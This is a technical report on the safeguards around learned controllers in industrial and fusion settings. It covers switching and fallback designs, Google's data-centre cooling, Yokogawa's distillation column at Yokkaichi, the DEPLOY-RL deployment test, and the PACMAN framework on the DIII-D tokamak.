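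Miller and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train the switching rule, with a reward for using the untrusted, learned controller and a penalty large enough to make any violation a net loss. In most of their simulated vehicle and aircraft scenarios, the trained rule used the learned controller significantly more than existing methods did. Their theorem applies to an optimal rule with a non-negative reward, so engineers would have to show that training had found such a rule. In a hazardous plant, a learned switching rule would also add a second learned component where the design most needs a simple one. A better backup controller, such as those Adhikary and Dey design for the largest possible region, is a more attractive way to reduce unnecessary switching.

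The strongest practical evidence on this question comes from fighter aircraft. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System simulates a fixed escape manoeuvre, rolling level and pulling up, and flies it if the predicted path comes too close to the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved an unconscious student pilot over Arizona in May 2016, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers measured when pilots would pull up and set the system to act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The F-16 system supervises people, but plant operators who lose production to false alarms have the same reason to disable a monitor.

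### Switching back and forth

A decision module that returns control as soon as the plant re-enters the safe range may have to take it back immediately. If the vessel's learned controller resumed at 110.9 °C and commanded full heat, the reading would be back at 111 °C in a twentieth of a second. Rapid switching wears out valves and disturbs the process. It can also make the plant unstable even when each controller is stable on its own, so Adhikary and Dey restrict which combinations of backups their method may switch between.

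The usual remedy is hysteresis, a gap between the threshold for taking control and the threshold for returning it. If the learned controller resumed only at 100 °C, the vessel would need at least 5.5 seconds to reach the switching point again. Damare and colleagues return control when the current trend suggests the plant will remain recoverable for several more steps. Phan and colleagues simulate the learned controller over a chosen period and return control only if no new switch would occur. In both designs the rule for switching to the backup stays active, so a poor return rule reduces performance but does not affect the safety proof.

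None of these rules helps if the learned controller has a lasting weakness. In the traffic test, the version with only a plant monitor repeatedly returned control to a learned controller that still could not handle light traffic. Wheatman and colleagues keep the timer in control for at least 60 seconds after each switch, which slows the cycle, and their forecast can prevent a return that would soon fail. The remaining option is a latch, which keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met, such as an operator's approval. This gives someone time to find out whether the plant or the learned controller caused the switch.

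## Google's data centres and a Japanese chemical plant under learned control

Two companies have published enough about learned controllers in commercial use to show which safeguards they chose. Google's controls the cooling in data centres. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, supplied one that moves two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

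### One cycle of Google's controller

Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, started with a system whose networks only recommended cooling settings. Further networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommendations stayed within operating limits. Google (2016) reported that the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40% in a live test. But operators had to vet and enter the settings, and they told the developers that this took too much effort. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced a version that controls the cooling directly.

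Every five minutes, software in the cloud takes a snapshot of readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software discards any combination that would break a safety limit or that it has low confidence in, then picks the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. It sends those settings to the data centre, where the local control system checks them again before applying them.

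Google's announcement contains no mathematics, but Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar algorithm in detail. DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane used it to run the cooling plants of a university campus and of a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. The controller read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. In each cycle it generated up to 100,000 combinations that satisfied 59 limits on the settings themselves. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 limited quantities in the plant. For a quantity with an upper limit u, a combination survived only if

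μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their spread (the standard deviation) and α was set to 1. Suppose that the chilled water must stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C) and the predictions average 44.4 °F. With a spread of 0.4 °F the combination passes, because the sum is 44.8 °F. With a spread of 0.8 °F the sum is 45.2 °F, and the controller discards it.

In 95% of cycles, the controller chose the surviving combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In the other 5% it explored, favouring combinations whose energy use was uncertain, because trying those would improve its predictions the most. The filter on plant limits applied in both cases.

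### The eight safeguards

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms. The uncertainty estimate is the only one that relies on the learned model's own measure of its reliability, and it is the most likely to mislead. A small spread means only that the networks' predictions are similar, and they can all be wrong in the same way, as voting models can. Luo and colleagues found that the predictions of their early networks often did not depend on the settings at all. The old rules had rarely varied the settings, so the data held little information about their effects. Prediction error was low anyway. The team caught the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected.

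Two-layer verification is more robust than a single check. The cloud software checks each action against limits that the data centre's operators set, and the local control system checks it against its own limits. If a bug in the cloud software lets an unsafe action through, the local check still blocks it, but neither check would work if the same limit were set wrongly in both places.

Google also monitors continuously for broken limits. If the controller violates one, the system automatically fails over to what Gamble and Gao call a "neutral state", which they do not define. The transfer is smooth, to prevent sudden changes to the equipment. A gradual transfer is sensible for pumps and chillers, but it has to fit within the process safety time. The system also keeps the cloud and the site in constant communication, presumably so that a lost connection does not leave the plant running on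 old settings.

The last two mechanisms are the site's conventional rules, which serve as the backup controller, and a human override that takes precedence over the learned controller. Together with the automatic failover, they amount to a Simplex-style switch, although Google has not published a recoverable set or a proof that the rules can always take over in time.

The Trane experiments used such a switch. A building accepted settings from the learned controller only after an operator enabled it. Control returned automatically to the rules if the controller broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Staff at DeepMind or Trane could also turn the controller off whenever its settings made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand.

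The controller sometimes had no permitted action because the limits contradicted one another. Building managers had never had to write their limits as inequalities, and one inequality combined seven measurements and manager-set values. The conventional rules also broke some of the written limits, which suggests that the limits were wrong at least as often as the controller was.

A chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the main supply thermometer, which had a limit of 45 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the main thermometer read exactly 45 °F. This saves energy and is correct if the main thermometer is accurate. But if the main thermometer had drifted, the water was too warm, and a monitor using the same thermometer would not have detected this.

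### Energy savings and the cost of the limits

Google's direct controller used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline when it started, and about 30% less after nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more training data. They also write that they accepted smaller savings by confining the controller to a narrow operating range, which they planned to widen later.

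They put no figure on that sacrifice. The drop from 40% in 2016 to 30% in 2018 is a poor estimate of it, because the 40% came from a live test of the advisory system and the 30% from a twelve-month average against past performance. Luo and colleagues offer better evidence that limits reduce savings, though they give no figure either. Several times they saw the conventional rules take an action that the learned controller would have chosen if its limits had allowed it. They relaxed those limits together with Trane.

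The savings were 9% at one site and 13% at the other. These figures are more trustworthy than Google's because the learned controller and the rules alternated daily for three months. The analysis compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and left out the two hours after each handover. Trane had also tuned the rules beforehand, so the baseline was stronger than it would be in most buildings.

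There is little public evidence of how Google's own controller has performed since 2018. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives a 2025 average of 9 units of overhead energy, for cooling and power distribution, for every 100 units that reach the computers, compared with an industry average of 54. But Google's figure reflects all of its energy-saving measures, and the page does not mention the learned controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Trane work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. According to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), Google's 2016 result is still the industry's best-known benchmark, and other operators may learn little about their own sites from reported savings. New trials continue, and Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*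 covers one that was due to start in July 2026.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The Yokkaichi plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. JSR owned the plant until April 2022, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. One of its columns separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid level in the column has to stay steady or product quality falls, and the column should be heated with as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as possible. Rain or snow can quickly upset the balance.

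PID control and more advanced model-based control had both failed to automate this job. Operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a report on a 2026 conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS. Yokogawa's controller replaced these manual adjustments and left the working PID loops unchanged. It sets the valve openings directly, with no PID loop in between.

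Yokogawa trained the controller in a simulator of the plant, using an algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Engineers then compared the controller's behaviour with live data and past operating data, including periods when the plant had problems (Yokogawa, 2022). They also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. After that, the controller operated the valves directly for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022.

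Existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown systems stayed active. Rule-based limits constrained the controller's commands, and operators could stop it and return to conventional operation. Yokogawa and JSR also planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

This resembles Google's arrangement except for the backup. Google's controller hands over to automatic rules, but Yokkaichi had none for these two valves, so its backup was an operator adjusting them every 15 minutes. Operators who no longer do this daily will get worse at it, and ENEOS has cited the retirement of experienced staff as one reason for wanting automation. The backup may therefore weaken the longer the learned controller works well.

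Stopping the AI by hand was also less simple than pressing a button. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls operators phoning several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nobody stopped it, and on the available evidence they were right not to. But an operator who phones first uses up process safety time, so a plant needs a clear rule that operators can stop the controller without permission.

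### Reported results and newer deployments

During the 35-day trial, operators never took over manually and no product fell outside specification. ENEOS kept using the controller and formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller ran stably through a year in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and that it used 40% less steam than manual control. According to a footnote, the 40% refers only to steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may not be all the steam the column uses. Sakura reports that by 2026 the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems.

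All these results come from Yokogawa, its customer ENEOS, or coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. ENEOS has reason to report accurately, since it pays for the steam and sells the butadiene, but neither company's account includes the operating data needed to check the figures independently. Yokogawa's accounts also disagree about whether the controller changed. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said the same control model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, and presented this as a sign of robustness. Its later case study describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown. If the case study is right, the results from the 35-day trial and those from the following years came from different controllers.

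Yokogawa has since taken the algorithm to a much larger site. In October 2025 it announced that several cooperating learned controllers were running the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Cook (2025) reports savings of 10–15% in steam and in amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% in electricity. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that the controllers were introduced in three phases and connected to Yokogawa's existing control system, so that the plant's safety functions still apply. The savings figures come from Yokogawa, and the deployment was still under detailed evaluation at the time.

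Learned control became an ordinary product feature in November 2026, when Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version of the company's main control system with AI functions as standard. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news summary, the learned controller runs inside the same station that executes the plant's ordinary control loops. This makes the controller easy for operators to supervise, but one hardware fault could disable both it and its conventional replacement, so the trips need separate hardware.

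### DEPLOY-RL and the decision to hand over control

ENEOS relied on engineers' and operators' judgement to decide when its controller was ready. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test for the same decision. The operator first writes a "deployment contract" that describes the conditions the plant is likely to meet (70% normal and 30% stressful in the experiments), sets the largest acceptable probability of failure (5%), and names a conventional fallback controller.

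A simulator then runs the learned controller under different amounts of sensor noise, delay and drift. Each run gets a score:

score = 1 − (0.5 × violations + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time).

The violation rate is how often the process breaks its limits, tail risk measures how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are, and recovery time is a fraction of the run. A score below 0.8 is a failure. For example, a violation rate of 10%, a tail risk of 0.2 and a recovery time of 20% give 0.85, a pass. A 10% violation rate may be tolerable for the moisture of paper, but it would not be for the pressure in a reactor, where an operator would have to count any violation as a failure.

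Testing every combination of conditions would take too long, so DEPLOY-RL searches for the places where the controller begins to fail. After 50 initial runs, a statistical model estimates the score μ for conditions nobody has simulated, along with its uncertainty σ. The next run goes where this sum is highest:

−|μ − 0.8| + βσ + γw.

The first term favours conditions close to the pass mark, the second favours poorly understood ones, and w favours conditions that are likely under the contract. β and γ set the balance. An extreme condition that the plant will almost never meet therefore gets few runs, even if the controller would fail badly there. This is efficient for estimating an overall failure rate, but it is a weakness for a hazardous plant because rare extremes cause many of the worst accidents.

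A neural network turns the search results into an estimate of the controller's risk, p. To correct for estimates that are too low, Jang and colleagues use 500 other controllers whose safety they have already established in fresh simulations. A safe controller gets an error of 0, and an unsafe one gets 1 − p. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 451st as the correction q. The decision is then simple:

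- deploy if p + q is at most 5%
- reject if p alone is above 5%
- abstain otherwise, and use the fallback.

With a correction of 2 percentage points, an estimated risk of 2% leads to deployment, 4% to abstention and 7% to rejection.

The guarantee is that a randomly chosen controller has at most a 10% chance of being both unsafe and approved. The share of approved controllers that are unsafe can be higher. If the method approved half of all controllers, one in five of those approved could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that the new controller comes from the same kind of training as the 500, which an operator with one specially built controller would struggle to show.

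Jang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated paper machine with 18 sensors and 3 actuators, and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant with 52 measured variables, 12 actuators and 21 kinds of disturbance.

| Averages over both processes | Approved controllers that were unsafe | Controllers given a definite decision | Simulations in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
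| Best earlier check (agreement among networks) | 8.6% | 79.8% | 320 |
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% | 152 |

On the paper machine, 3.7% of approved controllers were unsafe, compared with 5.1% on Tennessee Eastman. Without the option to abstain, the average rose from 4.4% to 16.4%, so that option accounts for much of the method's value.

Abstaining is only as safe as the fallback, though. By the same measure, ordinary PID control failed 22.3% of the time. Robust model predictive control, which plans commands ahead using a plant model and allows for errors in that model, failed 11.2% of the time. Jang and colleagues use a version of it with tighter limits as their fallback. In these simulations, an approved learned controller failed less often than the conventional ones, which is a good argument for learned control and against treating conventional control as automatically safe.

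The results also depend on how closely the contract matches real conditions. When conditions differed from it by 10%, the share of unsafe approvals rose to 7.2%, and at 30% it reached 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced the last figure to 9.2%. All these results come from simulation. Jang and colleagues accept that their guarantees hold only relative to the simulator, and recommend first running the controller in "shadow mode", where it proposes commands that do not reach the plant. The six months of manual entry at Yokkaichi went further than shadow mode, because the plant responded to the commands that operators accepted.

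### What years of operation prove

Four years of continuous running is about 35,000 hours. If no dangerous failure occurred in that time, the failure rate is below about one in 11,700 hours, or one in 16 months, with 95% confidence. The 35-day trial alone could only rule out rates above about one in 12 days. HSE's limit for an ordinary control system is one in 100,000 hours, so even the full record at Yokkaichi is far too short to show that the controller meets it. The calculation is also generous, because it treats the controller as unchanged throughout and ignores shutdowns.

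The record is still valuable evidence about normal operation. The controller has coped with winters, summers, maintenance and daily changes in the feed, and a sceptical plant manager would rarely have been convinced of that by simulation results. The record is much weaker evidence about how the controller would handle a blocked pipe, a failed level sensor or a feed unlike any in the simulator, because these events are rare and ENEOS has not reported how the controller behaved in any of them.

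Smooth operation at Google and ENEOS is even weaker evidence about the safeguards, because an interlock that never had to act could have been broken for years without anyone noticing. Neither company has published how often a limit blocked a command, how often control went to the backup, or how the plant behaved afterwards. The Trane experiments are more informative because bad sensor data and conflicting limits did disable the learned controller, and the buildings returned to rule-based control.

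Operators can collect this evidence deliberately by feeding false readings and forbidden commands to the safeguards while the plant is shut down, and by logging every intervention while it runs. They can also practise the handover. Luo and colleagues did so dozens of times in calm conditions when they alternated daily between the learned controller and the rules, though their purpose was to measure energy use. A scheduled day of manual control at Yokkaichi would use some extra steam, but it would keep the operators in practice for when they have to take back control of the valves.

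## The DIII-D tokamak and the checks around its learned controllers

At Yokkaichi, an operator could act as the backup because the two valves needed adjusting only every 15 minutes. An operator can't react fast enough to do this on a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, an electrically charged gas hotter than the core of the sun. Magnetic coils set the plasma's position and shape, particle beams and microwaves heat it, and valves supply gas. Tall, narrow plasmas hold their heat well, but any small vertical drift grows by itself. In one experiment on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, the growth rate was about 1,400 per second. At that rate, a displacement of 1 mm would reach 10 cm in about 3 milliseconds if nothing opposed it. A Princeton researcher interviewed in gHale's *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (2026) said a focused human operator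 needs seconds to respond.

The plasma control system, a set of real-time computers and software, steers the plasma throughout an experiment, called a discharge or a shot. If the system loses control, the plasma may suddenly lose confinement, which is called a disruption and can damage the machine. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional control loops at DIII-D, the largest tokamak in the United States. One loop estimates the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements and corrects it 4,000 times a second. Another corrects the plasma's vertical position 20,000 times a second.

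### Magnetic control at TCV

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced such loops at TCV with a single neural network. A conventional controller formed the plasma and held it in place until a preset time, 87.2 milliseconds into the main demonstration, when it handed all 19 coils to the network. The network then read 92 measurements and set 19 voltages 10,000 times a second, with 50 microseconds to compute each set. It raised the plasma current, stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 cm and reduced the current for shutdown. Although the network had trained only in a simulator, the typical error in the plasma's shape was 0.75 cm, well within the 2 cm target.

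Degrave and colleagues built the operating limits into the training. A simulated run ended with a large penalty if, for example, a coil current went too high. Like any penalty in a reward, this discourages violations but does not rule them out. They accept that their controllers may still cause disruptions, and advise adding a simpler fallback controller or an interlock on any tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions. The handover also happened at a set time, without Simplex's central test of whether the plasma was in a recoverable state.

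Training helped the network avoid one known hardware fault. TCV's power supplies could stick at zero output when a coil current changed direction and the requested voltage was too low. The researchers penalised currents near zero, and the network learned to use higher voltages when reversing a current. This approach works only for faults that engineers already know about.

Outside scientists had reservations. One told Physics World (*AI keeps fusion plasma in check*) that superconducting coils, which respond with a delay, might be harder to control this way than TCV's copper ones. Tracey, Michi and colleagues addressed the method's persistent errors and long training times, and improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation (*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, 2023). *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev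 and colleagues, 2026) lists later demonstrations of learned magnetic control on DIII-D and three Chinese machines.

A more recent design at TCV gives the network less direct control over the hardware. In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026), a network chooses target currents for the shaping coils, and conventional controllers set the voltages. Engineers can therefore enforce limits between the network and the coils. Many chemical plants use a similar arrangement, in which a learned controller sets the targets of PID loops.

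### Tearing instabilities at DIII-D

The next step at DIII-D was to prevent the tearing mode, an instability that breaks the plasma's nested magnetic surfaces and rejoins them into separate islands. Heat escapes, and the plasma often disrupts. Conventional control can respond only after the tearing has started.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network on past discharges to forecast the risk 25 milliseconds ahead, as a score T between 0 and 1. They then used this network as the simulator in which to train a controller. Its reward was

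R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise,

where β is the plasma pressure on a normalised scale and k is a chosen threshold. With k = 0.5, a plasma at a pressure of 2 earns a reward of 2 if T is 0.4, but −0.1 if T is 0.6. Training therefore favours the highest pressure that keeps the risk below the threshold.

The controller commanded only the total beam power and one feature of the plasma's shape. The conventional control system converted these commands into coil currents and individual powers for eight beams, and kept other quantities within limits the researchers had set. The researchers also had to smooth commands that changed too rapidly for the tokamak, according to a team member quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Researchers use AI to stabilise nuclear fusion reactions*.

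In a comparison discharge under conventional control, a tearing mode appeared at 2.6 seconds and the plasma disrupted half a second later. With learned control and a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7, the plasma lasted until the planned end of its steady phase. With the most cautious threshold, 0.2, the controller kept the estimated risk very low for five seconds, but then a large instability developed and the plasma disrupted. The network forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the controller commanded less beam power, but the power was already at the minimum the researchers had set to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state.

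That minimum was a clamp that stopped the controller from cutting power further, which might have saved the discharge. Seo and colleagues had left the clamp out of the training, so the controller had never had to work within it. With the clamp in the simulator, training might have produced a controller that acted earlier or relied more on the plasma's shape. Engineers who add a limit after training should test the controller again with the limit in place.

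### PACMAN and the layers beneath it

Most learned controllers for tokamaks began as separate projects. PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning), a framework from Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, hosts many of them at DIII-D. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, by PACMAN's developers Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), appeared as a preprint in November 2025 and later in the journal *Nuclear Fusion*, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026). The whole framework typically completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds, which is fast enough for heating and many instabilities but too slow for vertical drift, which faster loops still control.

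PACMAN runs at level 3, the top of three levels of software. An algorithm at this level might request a total beam power. A level 2 algorithm divides this request among the beams, and level 1 calculates the exact commands for the hardware. Level 2 has its own configured limits and may reject a request that breaks them. Rothstein and colleagues compare this to a control room, where the physicist operating the machine can tell a visiting scientist that a plan is not achievable.

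The lower levels can therefore stop a bad request even if PACMAN's limits contain a mistake. However, DIII-D does not enforce this three-level design, and some of its algorithms span two levels. The learned magnetic controller that Subbotin and colleagues tested sends its commands straight to the electronics that power the coils. These commands have a fixed range, but no other algorithm checks whether they suit the plasma.

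### A signal's path through PACMAN

PACMAN has four blocks, for inputs, models, controllers and outputs, and data move only forward through them. The controller that prevents tearing modes is a good example because it uses all four.

The input block collects temperatures, densities, magnetic readings and the current state of the heating systems. It also keeps data from the previous cycle, usually 10 or 20 milliseconds, to show how the plasma is changing. Its checks depend on the source of the data. The program that reconstructs the plasma's shape reports whether its calculation converged. For a temperature profile, a check can confirm that the values are above zero. A timestamp shows whether the newest reading is too old to use. The block passes any error on to the models and controllers, and staff can see after the shot which measurement needs repair.

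In the model block, a neural network estimates the probability of a tearing mode from the accepted data. Each model runs separately, so if one depends on another's result, developers have to combine them into one unit. This prevents one late result from delaying a chain of other models, and it should eventually let all the models run at the same time. Before running a model, PACMAN checks the errors from the input block, and it usually skips the model for that cycle if an essential measurement is missing or invalid.

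The controller block converts the probability into a request, in this case a new target for the microwave beams. Controllers can't communicate with one another either. If an error affects any sensor or model input to a controller, that controller issues no command.

The output block then looks for conflicts, where two controllers command the same actuator, for example when one commands more beam power and the other less. gHale writes that this stage resolves such conflicts, but for now it does so by sending neither command and informing the operators. Rothstein and colleagues call this method naive and suggest that one controller could later set a base level for an actuator while another adds a small correction.

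Finally, the output block clamps each command between a minimum and a maximum. The clamps cover gas valves, beam and microwave power, the angles of the microwave mirrors, and the currents in a set of additional coils. If the maximum were 10 megawatts, a request for 14 would become 10. Many of these limits are deliberately duplicated at lower levels of the control system.

A clamp treats a slightly excessive request and an absurd one alike. If a faulty network requested 500 megawatts, the clamp would turn that request into a command for full power, which would look acceptable. It would be safer to treat a request far outside the range as a controller error and use the clamp only for small excesses.

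### Five experiments

Rothstein and colleagues describe five experiments on DIII-D and mention four others. The table gives each model's calculation time and the time available in the control cycle.

| Controller or model | Objective | Actuators | Computing time (ms) | Time available (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Control pressure and an insulating layer inside the plasma | Particle beams, microwaves | 0.8 | 50 |
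| Tearing-mode controller | Prevent tearing modes | Microwave mirrors | 0.6 | 10 |
| Edge-burst predictor | Forecast bursts of energy from the plasma's edge | None | 0.2 | 2 |
| Wave controller | Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Particle beams | 0.65 | about 5 |
| Predictive profile controller | Match target profiles, such as density and rotation | Particle beams, microwaves, gas | 15 | 20 |

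The reinforcement learning controller had the most freedom, because only fixed limits constrained its choice of heating powers. One network identified the state of the insulating layer, and the result determined which of three other networks chose the powers. In the simpler wave controller, a learned model measured the strength of the waves, and an ordinary rule changed the beam power in proportion to how far that strength was from a target. Its users could also limit how fast the power changed, which a minimum and maximum do not do.

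The edge-burst predictor sent its forecast to a separate controller and issued no commands itself. Users could also replace the forecast with an artificial signal to test whether the rest of the system received it and responded correctly. Other plants should copy this feature.

These experiments show that PACMAN can run very different controllers on a real tokamak. They reveal less about its checks, because Rothstein and colleagues do not report how often an input failed, two commands conflicted or a clamp took effect. As with Google and ENEOS, good performance is only weak evidence that the safeguards work.

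The framework also makes it easier to change the learned parts. Installing the first model took months, but the second took a couple of days. The developers see an opportunity to retrain a model and install the new version the following week. The clamps and input checks can stay the same, so evidence about them remains valid when the model changes. Each new model still needs its own evidence, however, and weekly updates would leave little time to collect it.

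### The tearing-mode controller's thresholds

DIII-D has six gyrotrons, devices that heat the plasma with powerful microwave beams. The tearing-mode controller normally uses them to drive current away from the plasma's centre. If the predicted probability of a tearing mode rises above 10%, the controller turns one gyrotron's mirror to aim the beam at the magnetic surface where the tearing would begin. Above 20%, it redirects a second gyrotron, and so on, so a small rise in risk does not redirect all the heating.

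The controller smooths the probability before comparing it with the thresholds, so that a single bad reading does not move a mirror. Smoothing also delays the response. As an invented example, suppose each new smoothed value is 95% of the previous one plus 5% of the latest prediction, updated every 10 milliseconds. If the prediction is normally 2% and jumps to 100% for one cycle, the smoothed value reaches only 6.9%, and no mirror moves. If the prediction rises to 30% and stays there, the smoothed value takes 70 milliseconds to pass 10% and 210 milliseconds to pass 20%.

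The acceptable delay depends on how early the warning comes. One of the developers told Nuclear News that the model predicted a tearing mode about 200 milliseconds in advance. *Interpreting AI for Fusion* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2025) gives roughly the same figure for the time the system needs to redirect the microwaves and change the plasma. The mirrors alone take about 100 milliseconds. A 200-millisecond warning would therefore leave no spare time, and the second gyrotron in the example would start to move only after the tearing had begun.

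Other reports describe longer warnings. In tests on past discharges, Farre-Kaga and colleagues found that the model predicted most tearing modes more than 500 milliseconds ahead with a threshold of 20%. In the experiment's reference shot, the warning came about 400 milliseconds before the tearing. A designer should plan for the shortest credible warning, because a discharge may give only 200 milliseconds even when the median is 500.

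The model was trained on 6,050 discharges, of which 1,476 contained tearing modes. It predicted correctly in nine of the experiment's eleven shots. In three of them the controller redirected the microwaves, and no tearing mode appeared under conditions that had previously produced one. This is encouraging, but three shots are too few to estimate how often the method would fail.

### Sending no command

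When PACMAN encounters an error, it usually sends no command. Rothstein and colleagues chose this to protect the machine, but they admit that inaction is sometimes more dangerous than a bad action. Suppose the probability of a tearing mode reaches 15%, one gyrotron turns to its new target, and the measurements then fail. The controller issues no further commands, so the other five gyrotrons stay where they are even if the risk keeps rising.

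The rule for conflicting requests has the same weakness. If one controller requests less beam power to avoid an instability and another requests more to raise the pressure, neither request reaches the beams. A controller that only improves performance can therefore block one that protects the plasma. A fixed order of priority with protective commands first would resolve this direct conflict, but adding corrections to a base level would not.

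The safe state of a tokamak is a vessel with no plasma in it, and the control system has to reach that state gradually. A hot plasma can still do harm if left alone, and the control system can't always just turn off the heating. Seo and colleagues point out that lowering the pressure can itself cause a tearing mode under some conditions.

Rothstein and colleagues therefore propose that the future default be a designated ramp-down, a prepared sequence that shuts the plasma down safely. An experiment at TCV shows how this could go wrong. Wang and colleagues programmed an early ramp-down to start when the coil that drives the plasma current approached the end of its range. The ramp-down started as intended, and the plasma's current and height were well controlled as they fell. But the machine's disruption detector misclassified the rapid fall in current as a disruption and disabled hardware,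 which caused a real disruption.

Each function worked as designed. Engineers should have tested the two together and either slowed the ramp-down or adjusted the detector to allow for it. Letting the ramp-down switch off the detector would be worse, because a false command to ramp down would then remove a layer of protection.

A ramp-down triggered by a failed measurement must work without that measurement. One option is to plan the sequence in advance. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) tested sequences designed to tolerate uncertainty about the plasma. Ending a discharge after a single missing reading would waste many experiments, so PACMAN could first keep the last valid command for a few cycles. But the ramp-down must begin while the plasma is still recoverable, and three 20-millisecond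 cycles would use 60 of the 200 milliseconds of warning.

The response to a failed actuator can sometimes be milder. In the talk *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D*, Rothstein (2026) presented a controller called ECHO that adjusts the power and aim of the remaining gyrotrons when one fails during a shot. The plasma still receives roughly the intended heating if the other gyrotrons have enough spare capacity.

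PACMAN's present rule is tolerable on DIII-D because DIII-D is a research machine that can survive many disruptions. According to Seo and colleagues, only a few disruptions could irreversibly damage ITER, the much larger tokamak under construction in France. ITER would need a reliable shutdown sequence and separate hardware protection to use the same rule.

### Plausible but wrong

PACMAN's checks catch missing, old or impossible data and commands that conflict or exceed a limit. They don't compare a plausible command with what the plasma needs. A density reading that is 10% too high would pass these checks because it is still positive, recent and within its normal range. In Seo and colleagues' earlier model, an error of that size changed the estimated risk of tearing by about 20% on average. Near a threshold, this could cause a false alarm or prevent a valid one.

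Some inputs are harder to check because a neural network produces them. The tearing-mode and profile controllers both rely on a learned model that estimates temperature, density and other profiles from measurements. Such a model can produce a smooth, realistic profile that is wrong, and a test for negative temperatures will not find the error. Because both controllers use the same estimates, one error could make both fail at once, which is a common-cause failure.

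A model can also fail when its input data are accurate. The two wrong predictions in the eleven-shot experiment came from discharges with a lower plasma current, where a different instability triggered the tearing mode. Farre-Kaga and colleagues had excluded the magnetic signals that would have revealed this instability, because they had used such signals to label the training data and feared that the model would rely on them too heavily. In these shots, every input could pass its checks and the prediction could still be wrong.

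Subbotin and colleagues saw the effect of an unsuitable command in an earlier DIII-D experiment outside PACMAN. Their learned controller took over late in the discharge so that a failure would not spoil other scientists' work. The heating was stronger than in the discharge they had based the training on, and the controller produced 15% less total coil current. It kept the plasma's centre in place, but the outer edge moved much closer to the wall, even though the commands stayed within their permitted range.

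Better testing before a discharge can reduce this risk. Adishchev and colleagues tested a learned controller in a simulator of EAST, a Chinese tokamak, with 1,024 combinations of targets. The controller formed the desired plasma shape and held it to the end in almost three-quarters of the runs with target currents between 200 and 300 kiloamperes, but in only 28% of those between 300 and 350. An input check could use these results to reject unsuitable targets before the discharge begins.

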